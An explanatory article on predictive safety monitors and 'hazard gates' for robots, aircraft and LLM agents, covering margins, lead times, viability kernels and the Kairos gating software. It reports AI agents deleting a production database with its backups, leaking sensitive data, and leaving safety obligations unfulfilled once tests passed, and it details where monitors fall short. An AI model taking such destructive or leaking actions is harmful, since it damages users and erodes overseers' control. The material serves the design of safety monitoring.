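# Predicting when an AI system will leave its safe operating region: warning signals and hazard gates

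## Safe operating regions, limits and margins

Some safety monitors for AI systems check whether a system is within its limits now, and others try to predict whether it is about to leave them. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates the chance of a violation from past runs, and illustrates the difference with a household robot. The robot is making dinner and has put water on to boil when it is asked to fetch a package from the front porch. A safety rule says it must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. When the robot steps onto the porch, it has not broken the rule and both tasks are going well, but each minute there uses up a tenth of the time allowed. A monitor that only checks whether the rule has been broken will report no violation after nine minutes, just as it did after one.

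The *state* of a system is the facts about it and its surroundings that matter for safety at a given moment. For the robot, these are whether the stove is on, where the robot is, and how long it has been away. A *safety limit* is a condition that the state must satisfy, such as the ten-minute rule. The *safe operating region* consists of all states that satisfy every stated limit, and the *margin* is the distance from the present state to the nearest limit. Four minutes into the errand, the margin is six minutes. If someone turns the stove off, the rule no longer applies and the robot can stay away for longer than ten minutes.

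A safe operating region must be stated in enough detail to serve as a boundary. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that rely on learned components, treats a label like "indoor operation" as too broad because it leaves out the robot's tools, its load and how close people are. With a label that broad, a robot can easily leave the region its designers had in mind while still fitting the written description.

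The remaining terms concern time. Suppose the robot walks out at 18:00 and would stay away for fifteen minutes if nobody intervened. The *exit time*, when it first leaves the safe operating region, is 18:10. A *current-state check*, a rule that acts only on present sensor measurements, cannot trigger before then. The *forecast horizon* is how far ahead a prediction reaches. A monitor with a five-minute horizon can warn of the violation no earlier than 18:05. The *lead time*, the time from the first warning to the violation, is then at most five minutes. (Wang and colleagues call this "advance warning time".) The *reaction time* is how long an intervention needs to take effect. Switching the stove off remotely might take a second, walking back from the porch a minute, and getting hold of a neighbour with a key twenty minutes. A warning helps only if the lead time is at least as long as the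 reaction time, so five minutes is enough for the remote switch but not for the neighbour.

A system can therefore have a comfortable margin and still be unable to avoid breaking a limit. Suppose the errand is at a shop eight minutes' walk away, and nobody but the robot can turn off the stove. After six minutes of walking, the robot has four minutes of margin left but needs six to get back. It passed the *point of no return* at five minutes, when it still had half its allowed time left. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for AI agents, using control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. The states that break no limit include a smaller set from which some course of action can keep the system within its limits.

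### What an agent does in one step

Monitors of this kind mostly watch software. *When to Intervene?* (2026) defines an *LLM agent* as a system that uses a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text, to reason and plan towards a user's goal, and uses tools or interfaces to act. The tools may be functions that send an email or run a command, or a mouse and keyboard.

The agent works in a loop. It chooses an action, receives an observation (the contents of a file, say, or an error message), and chooses again in the light of everything so far. One turn of this loop is a *step*. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, write the record of a run after $t$ steps as

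$$\tau_t = ((a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_t, o_t)),$$

where $a_i$ is the action at step $i$ and $o_i$ the observation that came back. The next action follows the rule $a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \tau_t)$. Here $x$ is the user's task, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and the tilde means that the agent draws its action from a probability distribution. The same agent with the same task and the same history may do different things on different days, so a forecast about an agent is usually a forecast of probabilities.

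Forecast horizons for software agents are often measured in steps instead of seconds, and runs can be short. Runs in the *SafetyDrift* experiments (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) lasted 2 to 25 steps, with an average of 8.3, which leaves little room for long lead times. A step also has no fixed duration. Three steps of warning may be plenty for a program that can block the next action but far too little for a person who has to read a message first.

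An agent's limits need to cover required actions as well as forbidden ones. In the stove example, no rule forbids the robot from lighting a stove or fetching a package, and the danger comes from something it has failed to do. Feng and colleagues use the term "obligations" for safety-critical actions that a situation requires and the agent has not performed. In one of their cases, a coding agent added a "remember me" option to a web application and stopped once its tests passed. It had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie still worked after it should have expired.

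Such omissions were common. The team tested agents running the language model GLM-5.3 on a set of coding tasks. Among the runs that produced working code, 56.92% contained an unfulfilled obligation and 30.00% a forbidden action. Another language model labelled the runs, so the exact split should be treated with some caution, but the gap is wide. A limit on states covers both cases, because "an expired session still works" describes a bad state no matter who or what caused it.

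### Turning a limit into a number

To compute a margin, a monitor needs the limit in numerical form. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, give a clean example. An aircraft taxis along a runway in a flight simulator. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers it back towards the line. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, a figure that the team chose from the aircraft's size and taxiing speed, in line with earlier studies. Their *safety metric* is the actual distance minus the limit:

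$$y_t = |d_t| - 5,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance from the centreline in metres at time $t$. The bars discard the difference between left and right. At 2 metres from the line the metric is −3, at 4.5 metres it is −0.5, and at exactly 5 metres it is 0. Zero or more is a violation. Below zero, the size of the number is the margin.

A yes-or-no check discards most of the information about how close a system is to its limit. Successive readings of −3, −2 and −1 all pass, even though the aircraft is heading off the runway. Sharifi and colleagues use these graded readings to try to forecast the metric some seconds ahead.

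The formula uses the true distance, which the simulator supplies, rather than the network's estimate. In many of the simulated runs, the system taxied along an imaginary line parallel to the centreline and more than 5 metres to one side, mistaking it for the centreline. A metric based on the network's camera estimate would have shown an ample margin during these violations. A safety metric therefore needs a measurement that does not depend on the component it is meant to check.

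The aircraft also had to keep its heading within 5 degrees of the centreline. Metres and degrees can't be compared directly, so finding the nearer limit requires a common scale. A simple one is the percentage of each limit used. An aircraft 4 metres from the centreline and pointing 2 degrees away from it has used 80% of the distance limit and 40% of the heading limit, so the distance limit is nearer.

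Which side of a limit counts as positive is a convention, and papers differ on it. Pandya and colleagues make the safe side positive. In their example, a shopping assistant must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. The metric is the signed distance to that threshold, so a balance 300 dollars above it scores +300. In the aircraft study, a positive number means that the aircraft has already passed the limit.

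### Limits on what a software agent may disclose

Compliance with "do not send private data outside" is much harder to measure than with "stay within 5 metres", because neither "private" nor "outside" has a fixed meaning.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests office agents that retrieve documents and then write to somebody on a user's behalf. It sorts the retrieved entries into essential ones, which the task requires, and sensitive ones, which this particular recipient should not see. For example, the lowest price a seller would accept must be kept from the other side in a negotiation, though a manager may need to know it. Agents leaked more to superiors than to subordinates, and generally more to colleagues than to external recipients, so a limit that covered only messages leaving the company would miss many of the leaks.

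Both this test and the next one rest on *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that whether a flow of information is proper depends on whom the data concern, what kind of data they are, who sends them to whom, and on what terms. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a contract for every task so that a program can check this. For each protected item, the contract lists the person concerned, the type of data (from a fixed list of 39), a description, the exact value, and the people who must not receive it.

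A language model then judges each candidate item nine times, three times in each of three roles: a person strict about privacy, a pragmatist, and someone mostly unconcerned. The item stays in the contract only if all three roles agree that disclosing it would be wrong. A further check compares the contract with the text of a privacy policy. The procedure is careful, but requiring unanimity drops the borderline cases that people argue about, and judgments from one model playing three roles are weaker evidence than judgments from three people.

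Even with a contract, someone has to decide whether a message disclosed a given item, because an agent can paraphrase. Fu and colleagues use a language model for this. Its verdicts matched human labels in 83% to 91% of cases, which would be too unreliable for an aircraft's position sensor.

Fu and colleagues report the share of sensitive entries that the agent disclosed, and whether it disclosed any at all. Both figures stay at zero until a leak happens, so they don't measure how close the agent came to one. An agent that has never opened a personnel file scores zero, and so does an agent that has pasted the file into a draft addressed to the wrong person. Forecasting a leak therefore requires a proxy for distance from it. Dhodapkar and Pishori, for instance, use ordered risk levels based on the sensitivity of the data the agent has read, the tools it has used, and whether its actions can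 be undone. The gaps between these levels can't be assumed equal.

### Drift, accumulation and jumps

Systems leave the safe operating region in at least three ways, and each suits a different kind of warning.

One is slow drift, in which a measured quantity moves gradually towards its limit, as with the minutes on the porch or an aircraft edging away from its line. The natural way to warn of it is to extend the trend to the point where it crosses the limit. Sometimes the drift is visible only indirectly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists repeated replanning, rising uncertainty and more frequent activation of safety filters as possible signs of a shrinking margin, even when no single event is a failure.

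A system can also leave its safe region by accumulation, when a series of steps that are each acceptable alone add up to a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share the summary with the team. It searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves the material to a working file and sends the result, which still contains raw customer data, through an external email service. A checker that looked at each action separately would probably approve all of them. No single measurement moves steadily towards a limit in this case, so a warning has to draw on the whole run, for example by estimating how often earlier runs that had reached a similar point went on to a violation.

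The last is a sudden jump. In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The cloud provider's interface then wiped the backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task and puts the outage at 30 hours. The deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to extrapolate a trend or react. A useful warning would have had to come before the command ran, based on a prediction of its effects. Systems that flip abruptly because of their own internal dynamics may also show statistical signs beforehand.

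Real runs mix these patterns, and a run that begins as accumulation can end in a jump. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, an agent on the second-lowest of five risk levels had a 13% chance of going straight to a violation at its next step.

A monitor can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. The *detection rate* is the share of violations that came after a warning. The *false positive rate* is the share of safe runs in which the monitor raised a warning. The *base rate* is the share of all runs, with or without a warning, that contain a violation. It was 53% (38 of 72) in the runs Dhodapkar and Pishori used to test their monitor, where they had designed the tasks to include opportunities for a violation.

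## When a forecast can act earlier than a check of the present state

A current-state check is hard to argue with, because the aircraft either is or is not more than 5 metres from the centreline. A forecast can be wrong, so adding one needs a justification. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. Intervening takes time.
2. Crossing the limit is costly or hard to undo.
3. The system's future is predictable for longer than the reaction time.
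4. Acting on a wrong forecast costs less than missing a real crossing.

Acting on a forecast makes sense only when four conditions hold, and in practice they often don't. Interventions must take time, or the system could wait until it reached the limit. Crossing the limit must do damage that is hard to repair, or someone could fix it afterwards. The future must be predictable beyond the reaction time; otherwise, forecasts would come too late or be little better than guesses. And false alarms must not do more harm than crossings, or it would be better to ignore the forecasts.

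### Reaction time on the runway

Suppose the taxiing aircraft drifts sideways at 0.5 metres a second, and a steering correction has no effect for 3 seconds, then stops the drift at once. If a check triggers the correction at 5 metres, the aircraft drifts another 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 metres and ends up at 6.5 metres, which is over the limit even though the check worked as designed.

To prevent this, the correction has to start while the distance already covered plus the distance still to come is no more than 5 metres. The latest possible moment is when

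$$d + 3v = 5,$$

where $d$ is the distance from the centreline in metres and $v$ the sideways speed away from it. At 0.5 metres a second, that happens at 3.5 metres.

A real reaction time has several parts. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, calculate the lead time that a mobile robot needs as

$$T_{\text{required}} = T_{\text{reaction}} + \frac{v}{b} + T_{\text{margin}},$$

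where $v$ is now the robot's speed, $b$ its braking deceleration and $T_{\text{margin}}$ some time to spare. A robot that moves at 1 metre a second and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 2 seconds to stop. With half a second each for reaction and margin, it needs 3 seconds of warning. At twice the speed it needs 5.

The team used this formula to grade warnings from vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on recordings of three kinds of robot. The recordings contained 86 unsafe events, mostly people or obstacles coming too close. A warning counted as actionable if it left at least the required time before the event, and at most 5 seconds more. Two of the set-ups warned before 84 of the 86 events (97.7%), but no set-up gave an actionable warning for more than 19 (22%). In the set-up that reached 19, another 49 warnings came too early, 11 too late, and 7 events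 had no warning.

A robot can still stop on a warning that comes too early, but it may be stopping for something that would have resolved itself. The models were also fairly small and not trained for this task, so larger models or ones trained for it may do better. Still, the share of events with some warning is a poor estimate of the share that a robot could have avoided in time.

### Tightening the limit instead

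The designer may not need a forecast, because they could keep the same rule and move the check inwards to 3.5 metres. The table compares the options at three drift speeds.

| Sideways speed | Check at 5 m: aircraft stops at | Check at 3.5 m: aircraft stops at | Forecast rule: triggers at | Forecast rule: aircraft stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 5.3 m | 3.8 m | 4.7 m | 5.0 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 6.5 m | 5.0 m | 3.5 m | 5.0 m |
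| 1.0 m/s | 8.0 m | 6.5 m | 2.0 m | 5.0 m |

The fixed buffer works at 0.5 metres a second. At 1 metre a second it fails by as much as the original check did at half that speed. At 0.1 it triggers 15 seconds before the crossing, when 3 would do, and many such slow drifts would correct themselves. The forecast rule adapts to all three speeds. (It stops the aircraft exactly on the limit, so a real system would add a little to spare.)

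The buffer of 1.5 metres is 3 seconds multiplied by 0.5 metres a second, so it is a forecast that assumes one fixed speed. A cautious designer could assume the highest plausible speed and put the check at 2 metres. That would be safe at all three speeds, but an aircraft wandering harmlessly 2 metres from the line would keep triggering the check. The objection is therefore right where speeds hardly vary, or where unnecessary interventions do almost no harm.

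Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, compared the two approaches in simulation. A test pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way, in an aircraft whose exact handling is unknown. The pilot must abort before the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the alarm must come at least a quarter of a second before that. One monitor used the present acceleration, and the other used the acceleration predicted for a quarter of a second later. The team set both thresholds from simulated unsafe flights so that each monitor would miss no more than a chosen share of violations. For the first monitor, this amounts to choosing the fixed buffer from data. The predictive monitor raised fewer false alarms, even though its predictor was only a linear formula applied to the last three readings.

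The forecast in the rule for the taxiing aircraft assumes that sideways speed stays constant for 3 seconds. If the drift speeds up by 0.2 metres a second every second, an aircraft that triggers the rule at 3.5 metres will be at 5.9 metres 3 seconds later, past the 5-metre limit. The rule also allows an aircraft with no sideways speed to sit at 4.9 metres indefinitely, where one gust of wind would push it past the limit. *Characterizing the Effects of a Vertical Time Threshold* describes rules for keeping unmanned aircraft clear of other traffic that use distance thresholds as well as time thresholds. An equivalent rule on the runway would address the second problem by triggering when $d + 3v$ reaches 5 or when $d$ alone reaches, say, 4.5.

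### When the other premises fail

Some losses are so easy to recover from that a forecast adds almost nothing. Cloud providers sell spare computers at a discount and can take them back at short notice, in which case a program loses all the work since its last save. In *Argus*, Chakravertty and Rayyan (2026) interrupted a small synthetic training job at random, every two minutes on average. With no protection, the job wasted 202 seconds of computing per run. Saving only when the provider's two-minute notice arrived still wasted 169 seconds. Saving at regular intervals, without a forecast, reduced the waste to 4.3 seconds, and saving ahead of predicted interruptions reduced it to zero. Chakravertty and Rayyan set the amount of advance notice by hand, so the result doesn't show that a trained predictor would have reached zero. The PocketOS deletion was far harder to recover from, because it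 erased the backups along with the database.

How much harm a crossing does also depends on where the designers set the limit. In the taxiing example used by *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), exceeding the permitted offset is a hazard that could lead to an accident, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) sets the permitted offset at 2 metres for its aircraft. A limit like this already provides a buffer. If there are another ten metres of pavement beyond it, an aircraft that stops 1.5 metres past the limit is still on the runway and undamaged.

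Predictability is the premise that most often determines whether a forecast can act earlier. In driving, the standard simple forecast is time-to-collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. *EvoEye* (2026) compared this formula with a learned monitor in two driving scenarios, at a target false positive rate of 5%. For the collisions each method caught, the average lead time was 1.2 to 1.3 seconds with the formula and 2.3 to 2.5 seconds with the learned monitor.

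General-purpose models that watch video do worse. In *PaSBench-Video* (2026), among first warnings given after the danger became visible and before the accident, the median came 1.7 seconds before the accident, and 35.1% came less than a second before. Automatic brakes can act in that median time, but a person who has to notice the warning, look up and decide often can't, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves many contact, balance and collision hazards to automatic protection. None of these typical lead times would be enough for the aircraft with the 3-second reaction time.

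Before a car cuts in from the next lane, position and speed can also look the same in a dangerous scene as in a harmless one. Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, therefore predict the other driver's manoeuvre from clues such as sideways movement and the gaps in each lane. Their simulated car without prediction took account of the other vehicle only once it had entered the lane, so it braked 0.97 seconds before impact and crashed.

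With prediction, the car responded about 3.5 seconds before the same moment and avoided the crash. It could also respond more gently, with peak deceleration falling from 6.4 to 4.4 metres per second squared when it braked, and to 0.6 when it had a free lane to move into. The team ran each strategy three times in a scenario designed to be risky and gives figures from one representative run of each, so the results show how prediction can help but not how often it would.

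Finally, acting on a wrong forecast can cause harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping at once is dangerous for a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous. Forecasting too far ahead can be as bad as forecasting wrongly. Chakravertty and Rayyan's predictive policy looked 600 seconds ahead when interruptions came every 120 seconds, so it kept saving and moving the job. It saved 222 times per run, compared with 24 for the regular schedule, and only one run in five finished. In a separate test with interruptions every 20 seconds, 2 seconds of lead time was enough to avoid all waste, while 60 seconds nearly tripled the running time.

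A milder intervention makes this premise easier to satisfy. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) pairs a taxiing aircraft with a detector that flags camera images likely to mislead the controller. The aircraft slows a little more with each flagged image, until an image is not flagged. In two runs where the ordinary controller steered the aircraft off the runway, slowing down kept it on. A false alarm only slows the aircraft, whereas an emergency stop would block the runway.

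### Memory without prediction

Monitors that forecast usually also keep a record of the run, and the forecast can easily be credited with what the record achieved. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from sending anything outside the company once it has read customer data. To enforce this rule, a check only needs to store whether the agent has read that data. It would have stopped the customer-feedback summary from going out without predicting anything. It is still a check of the present state, but that state includes part of the past.

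Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give an example from payments. An agent sends \$4,800 to the same destination five times. Each transfer looks normal, but together they suggest that somebody is splitting a large sum to stay below a reporting threshold. The proposed system has a health index, whose trend it extrapolates to predict trouble, and a separate component that matches sequences of actions against known patterns. In the worked example, the index stays in its safe range throughout, and the pattern matcher blocks the last transfer. The forecast contributes nothing. (This is a calculation on paper, as the framework has had no experimental test.)

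*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) separates checking the present state from forecasting. Its basic monitor tracks rules such as "do not ship the product until payment is confirmed" and reports after each step whether the agent has satisfied the rule, violated it, or done neither yet. An additional program, the predictive monitor, estimates the probability of a violation within the next $k$ steps. It can do this by having the agent's model generate several possible continuations and counting how many break the rule. Because the forecast runs separately, an experimenter can switch it off and measure what it adds.

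A forecasting monitor that beats a memoryless check has not yet shown that its forecasts helped, because the advantage could come from its memory. It should be compared with a check that has the same memory. For example, the monitor built by Dhodapkar and Pishori computes probabilities of a future violation, but it raises its alarm when the agent reaches a risk level called MILD, typically 3 to 4 steps before the violation. A plain rule that triggered at that level would give much the same warnings.

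In the flight-test study, one version of the monitor received the same three readings but did not predict the next state, and it performed worse than the version that did. Both had the same amount of memory, so memory can't explain the difference.

### The viability kernel

The runway calculation is a simple case of a general idea from viability theory, the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin's study of systems that have to stay within constraints. Let $K$ be the set of permitted states, here the safe operating region. The *viability kernel* is the smaller set that Pandya and colleagues distinguish within it: the states from which the system can stay in $K$ forever. In the form that Marín and Chaudhary take from Aubin, it is

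$$\text{Viab}(K) = \{x_0 \in K : \text{some } x(\cdot) \text{ starting at } x_0 \text{ has } x(t) \in K \text{ for all } t \ge 0\},$$

where $x(\cdot)$ is a possible course of the system over time. In these terms, a point of no return is a state in $K$ but outside the kernel.

With the 3-second delay, the kernel for an aircraft drifting away from the centreline contains the states where $d + 3v$ is at most 5. An aircraft at 4 metres that drifts at 0.1 metres a second is inside the kernel, since it can stop at 4.3 metres. One that drifts at 0.5 metres a second from the same position is outside, since it can't stop before 5.5 metres. Both have a margin of 1 metre, so a check that measures only the margin can't distinguish them.

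The kernel depends on the available interventions as well as on the system. If the steering responded in 1 second, the second aircraft could stop at 4.5 metres and would be back inside the kernel. Designers can therefore often choose between predicting further ahead and intervening faster, which doesn't add the risk of a wrong forecast.

The definition requires only that some safe course exists. A system inside the kernel may take a different one, so a monitor has to intervene before the system leaves the kernel, which can be well before it leaves $K$. Marín and Chaudhary prove that their system always has a permitted action, because it can always shut the agent down. This is reassuring for an agent that makes payments, but switching off a robot that is holding up a heavy load may itself be the violation, so having a stop button does not guarantee that every state is inside the kernel.

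Finding the kernel requires a model of what the system can do. With such a model, the monitor in *Predictive Varanus* (2026) can report that a violation is inevitable before it happens, whereas the ordinary monitor it extends rejects a run only at the first illegal event. Running both monitors took 1.84 milliseconds per event. Once a violation is inevitable, the system has already passed the point of no return. The warning leaves time to limit the damage, but preventing the violation would require an intervention that the model doesn't include. Nobody has a complete model of this kind for agents built on language models, and Dhodapkar and Pishori instead estimate points of no return from how past runs ended.

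### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft are a case where all four premises hold. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the US Air Force had 34 such accidents with F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

An earlier system on the F-16 only warned the pilot. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes the warnings as usually late and sometimes false. A warning is also useless to a pilot who has fainted. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* argues that reducing accidents substantially further would require a system that takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and hands control back. The resulting system, Auto GCAS, continuously compares the aircraft's predicted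 path with a profile of the terrain and pulls the aircraft up if the two are about to meet.

A rescue in 2016 shows how little time there can be. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that a trainee pilot from an allied country lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and survived because the system activated. According to cockpit display figures in AviationSafetyX Wiki's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the aircraft dived ever more steeply for twenty seconds from just over 17,000 feet. The system began its recovery at 8,760 feet (2,670 metres), when the aircraft was flying at 652 knots and pointing almost 55 degrees below the horizon. At that speed and angle, it was losing about 270 metres of height every second and would have reached sea level in about ten seconds.

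Pulling out of such a dive takes time and height, and hitting the ground is irreversible. The path over the next few seconds is predictable because it follows from the aircraft's speed, direction and known handling, and the terrain doesn't move. A mistaken pull-up usually interrupts the flight only briefly. A fixed buffer would work badly here, as it would on the runway, because a minimum altitude high enough to save this pilot would trigger constantly on the low flights that fighter pilots make on purpose.

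*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. AFRL also states that flights into terrain cause 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of them, though the 98% is an estimate of the system's capability rather than a count of actual rescues.

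Neither count includes needless pull-ups, which matter because pilots may switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) therefore assessed needless interruptions as well as protection when it evaluated a version that NASA designed and tuned for a small civilian aeroplane.

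## What a hazard gate is and how it is specified

A hazard gate can be defined as a rule that blocks, pauses or restricts a system when a predicted hazard passes a set threshold. The term has no standard definition. One software project uses it for a narrow class of simulated catastrophes, and designers of similar mechanisms use other names. *LEASH* (2026), which covers robots run by an AI planner, has three "safety gates", while *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) has a "decision gate" and an "action gate".

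That sentence leaves out many details. Two teams could each install a gate against leaving the stove on, and one gate would switch the stove off while the other emailed the owner. The table gives the missing details for the kitchen robot, using invented settings. The right-hand column contains the five items that *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks designers to specify for every condition they monitor.

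| Part of the gate | Example: the kitchen robot | Matching item in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard predicted | More than ten minutes out of the kitchen with the stove on | Assumption or constraint monitored |
| Signal, and how often the gate reads it | Stove switch, robot's position and time away, every 30 seconds | Signal and update rate |
| Forecast horizon | Five minutes | None |
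| Threshold | Predicted chance of a violation above 20% | Threshold or decision rule |
| Response and its deadline | Switch the stove off remotely before minute ten | Required response and deadline |
| Who may override | The owner, if somebody else is watching the stove | Authority that confirms or resolves the event |
| Reset | Robot back in the kitchen, and the owner agrees to relight the stove | None |

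The survey's list doesn't include a horizon because it also covers current-state checks, which don't need one. The survey covers resetting separately, recommending that a robot resume only once the problem is resolved and its authority renewed, and that designers limit how often it tries to recover by itself. The list matches only loosely on authority, since a person who confirms that an event happened may have no power to cancel the gate's decision.

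The parts also constrain one another. If a violation comes within the horizon just after a reading, the gate can't respond until the next one. So even with perfect forecasts, a gate needs

$$H \ge \Delta + R,$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $\Delta$ the time between readings and $R$ the reaction time. With a five-minute horizon and a reading every 30 seconds, the worst lead time is four and a half minutes. For the neighbour, who takes twenty minutes, the horizon would have to be at least 20.5 minutes. That is longer than the whole ten-minute allowance, so no forecast made after the robot leaves could rescue that design.

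*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of safety checks for agents that use tools, defines a gate more formally. The gate takes the effects of past actions, the proposed action and a set of scores from automated judges, then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes a different one. It must decide before an irreversible action takes effect. A gate is *sound* if no run it lets through breaks the safety rule, and *transparent* if it never changes a run that would have complied anyway.

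Either property is easy to get alone. A gate that allows everything is transparent, and one that blocks everything is sound as long as doing nothing breaks no rule. (In the kitchen it would, because the stove would stay on.) A gate that acts on uncertain forecasts will rarely be transparent, since some of the runs it interrupts would have turned out fine. The paper measures this cost as

$$U(g) = \Pr[\,g \text{ alters } a_t \mid \text{the proposed } a_t \text{ is compliant}\,],$$

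the chance that gate $g$ changes an action that was within the rules. This counts actions, whereas the false positive rate counts runs, and the two can look very different. If a gate wrongly alters 1% of compliant actions, and these errors are independent, a run of 50 compliant actions has about a 40% chance of at least one needless interruption.

### The three gates in Kairos

The project that uses the term "hazard gate" is Kairos, software from AnankeLabs that checks an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. Kairos is a small project, not an industry standard, but it is a useful example because it includes a current-state check, a one-step forecast and a longer forecast, and gives them different amounts of authority.

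AnankeLabs' *The Fly-by-Wire System* explains how Kairos reduces an agent's situation to two numbers. Lambda ($\lambda$) is growth pressure, roughly how hard the agent is pushing towards its objectives. Gamma ($\gamma$) is structural stability, the margin the agent keeps from dangerous states. Kairos computes both from measurements such as a capability index and an alignment score, then feeds them into a simulation. Three gates, listed here in order of precedence, use the results.

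| Gate | When it rejects | How far it looks ahead | Can an operator override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Every simulated future ends in loss, or two agents' moves conflict | Several possible futures | No |
| State | Gamma is below a set floor | Not at all | Yes |
| Action | The simulated action leads to a warning or a loss | One simulated step | Yes |

The state gate simply checks the current state. In a sample response from AnankeLabs' *Architecture*, gamma is 0.68, above the floor of 0.20, so the request passes.

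For the action gate, a small program called a mapper translates the proposed action into one of three moves. AnankeLabs' *Action Gating* defines "left" as a cautious move, such as reducing scope, "stay" as a move that changes little, and "right" as an expansive move, such as loosening constraints. The engine then copies its current state, simulates one step with that move, checks for warnings or losses, and discards the copy.

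The forecast can only be as good as this translation. If a mapper labels both deleting a test file and deleting a production database as "right", the simulation will treat them alike. If nobody has written a mapper for a type of action, the software falls back on the state gate, so unfamiliar actions get less scrutiny than familiar ones.

The hazard gate covers two situations, which AnankeLabs' *Hazard Gating* calls "basin collapse" and "paradox". In a basin collapse, every simulated future ends in a loss. In viability theory's terms, the simulated agent has left the viability kernel. In a paradox, two or more agents make incompatible moves, such as one closing an account while another schedules payments from it. The simulation includes the other agents' expected moves instead of holding those agents still, because some conflicts appear only when both agents move.

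If the hazard gate fires, its rejection stands regardless of the other two gates. AnankeLabs' *The Evaluation Pipeline* also puts the hazard gate first, but the diagram in *Architecture* puts it last. *Architecture* also describes basin collapse as a preview that predicts "a loss event", without requiring every future to end in one. Under that looser definition, the gate would reject much more, even though an agent can often avoid a single bad future by choosing differently.

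Kairos also has an observe mode, which runs all the detection and records any hazard but lets every action pass. AnankeLabs recommends this mode for new deployments. Its main value is that people can check the forecasts by seeing whether the predicted loss follows. Once a gate blocks an action, it is hard to tell whether the loss would have followed.

The published evidence for Kairos is limited, and none of it shows that the hazard gate predicts real losses. AnankeLabs ran a language model on six tasks in a sandbox, ten times each with the gates enforced and ten times without, but no task exercised the hazard gate. The action gate blocked all 48 risky tool calls, the state gate fired in all 20 runs meant to trigger it, and the gates blocked no safe tasks. The testers had assigned the risky tools to "right" in advance and had set a low alignment score for the state-gate runs, so these results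 mostly show that the software applies its settings.

AnankeLabs' *CI-Gated Proof of Correctness* includes the hazard gate in a suite of 52 automated software tests and reports that all of them pass. The tests check that the code returns the intended decision when the simulation predicts a collapse, but they can't show that a real collapse would have followed. AnankeLabs' *Measuring the Breaking Point of Autonomous Systems* describes a larger exercise, which ran 86,400 synthetic snapshots and intercepted 3.55% of actions at a floor of 0.20. That figure measures how often the gate intervened, and its accuracy can't be judged without real outcomes. The company is looking for partners who can supply data from deployed agents.

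### The ban on human override

Operators can overrule the state gate and the action gate only with a signed digital token. According to AnankeLabs' *Human-in-the-Loop Override*, an authorised person signs the token, which records who approved the request and why. It works once, for one exact request, and expires after a set time. The hazard gate does not accept tokens, allow retries or refer requests to a person.

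The company reasons that the floor for gamma is a threshold somebody chose and an action preview is "a prediction, not a certainty", so an operator may have information the software lacks. It treats a basin collapse differently because, if every path ahead ends in loss, approving the action doesn't create a new path and so can't make the state safe.

That argument is valid, but its premise comes from a simulation. The same engine finds a basin collapse and produces the one-step previews, which operators may dispute. Kairos therefore gives the most authority to the forecast that should be hardest to get right, because errors have more steps to build up when the engine looks across all futures than when it looks one step ahead.

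The rule gives some protection against random error. One surviving path is enough to keep the gate from firing, so a mistake about a single path will usually do no harm. This protection doesn't extend to systematic mistakes. If a faulty sensor makes gamma look far too low, every simulated path starts from the same wrong value.

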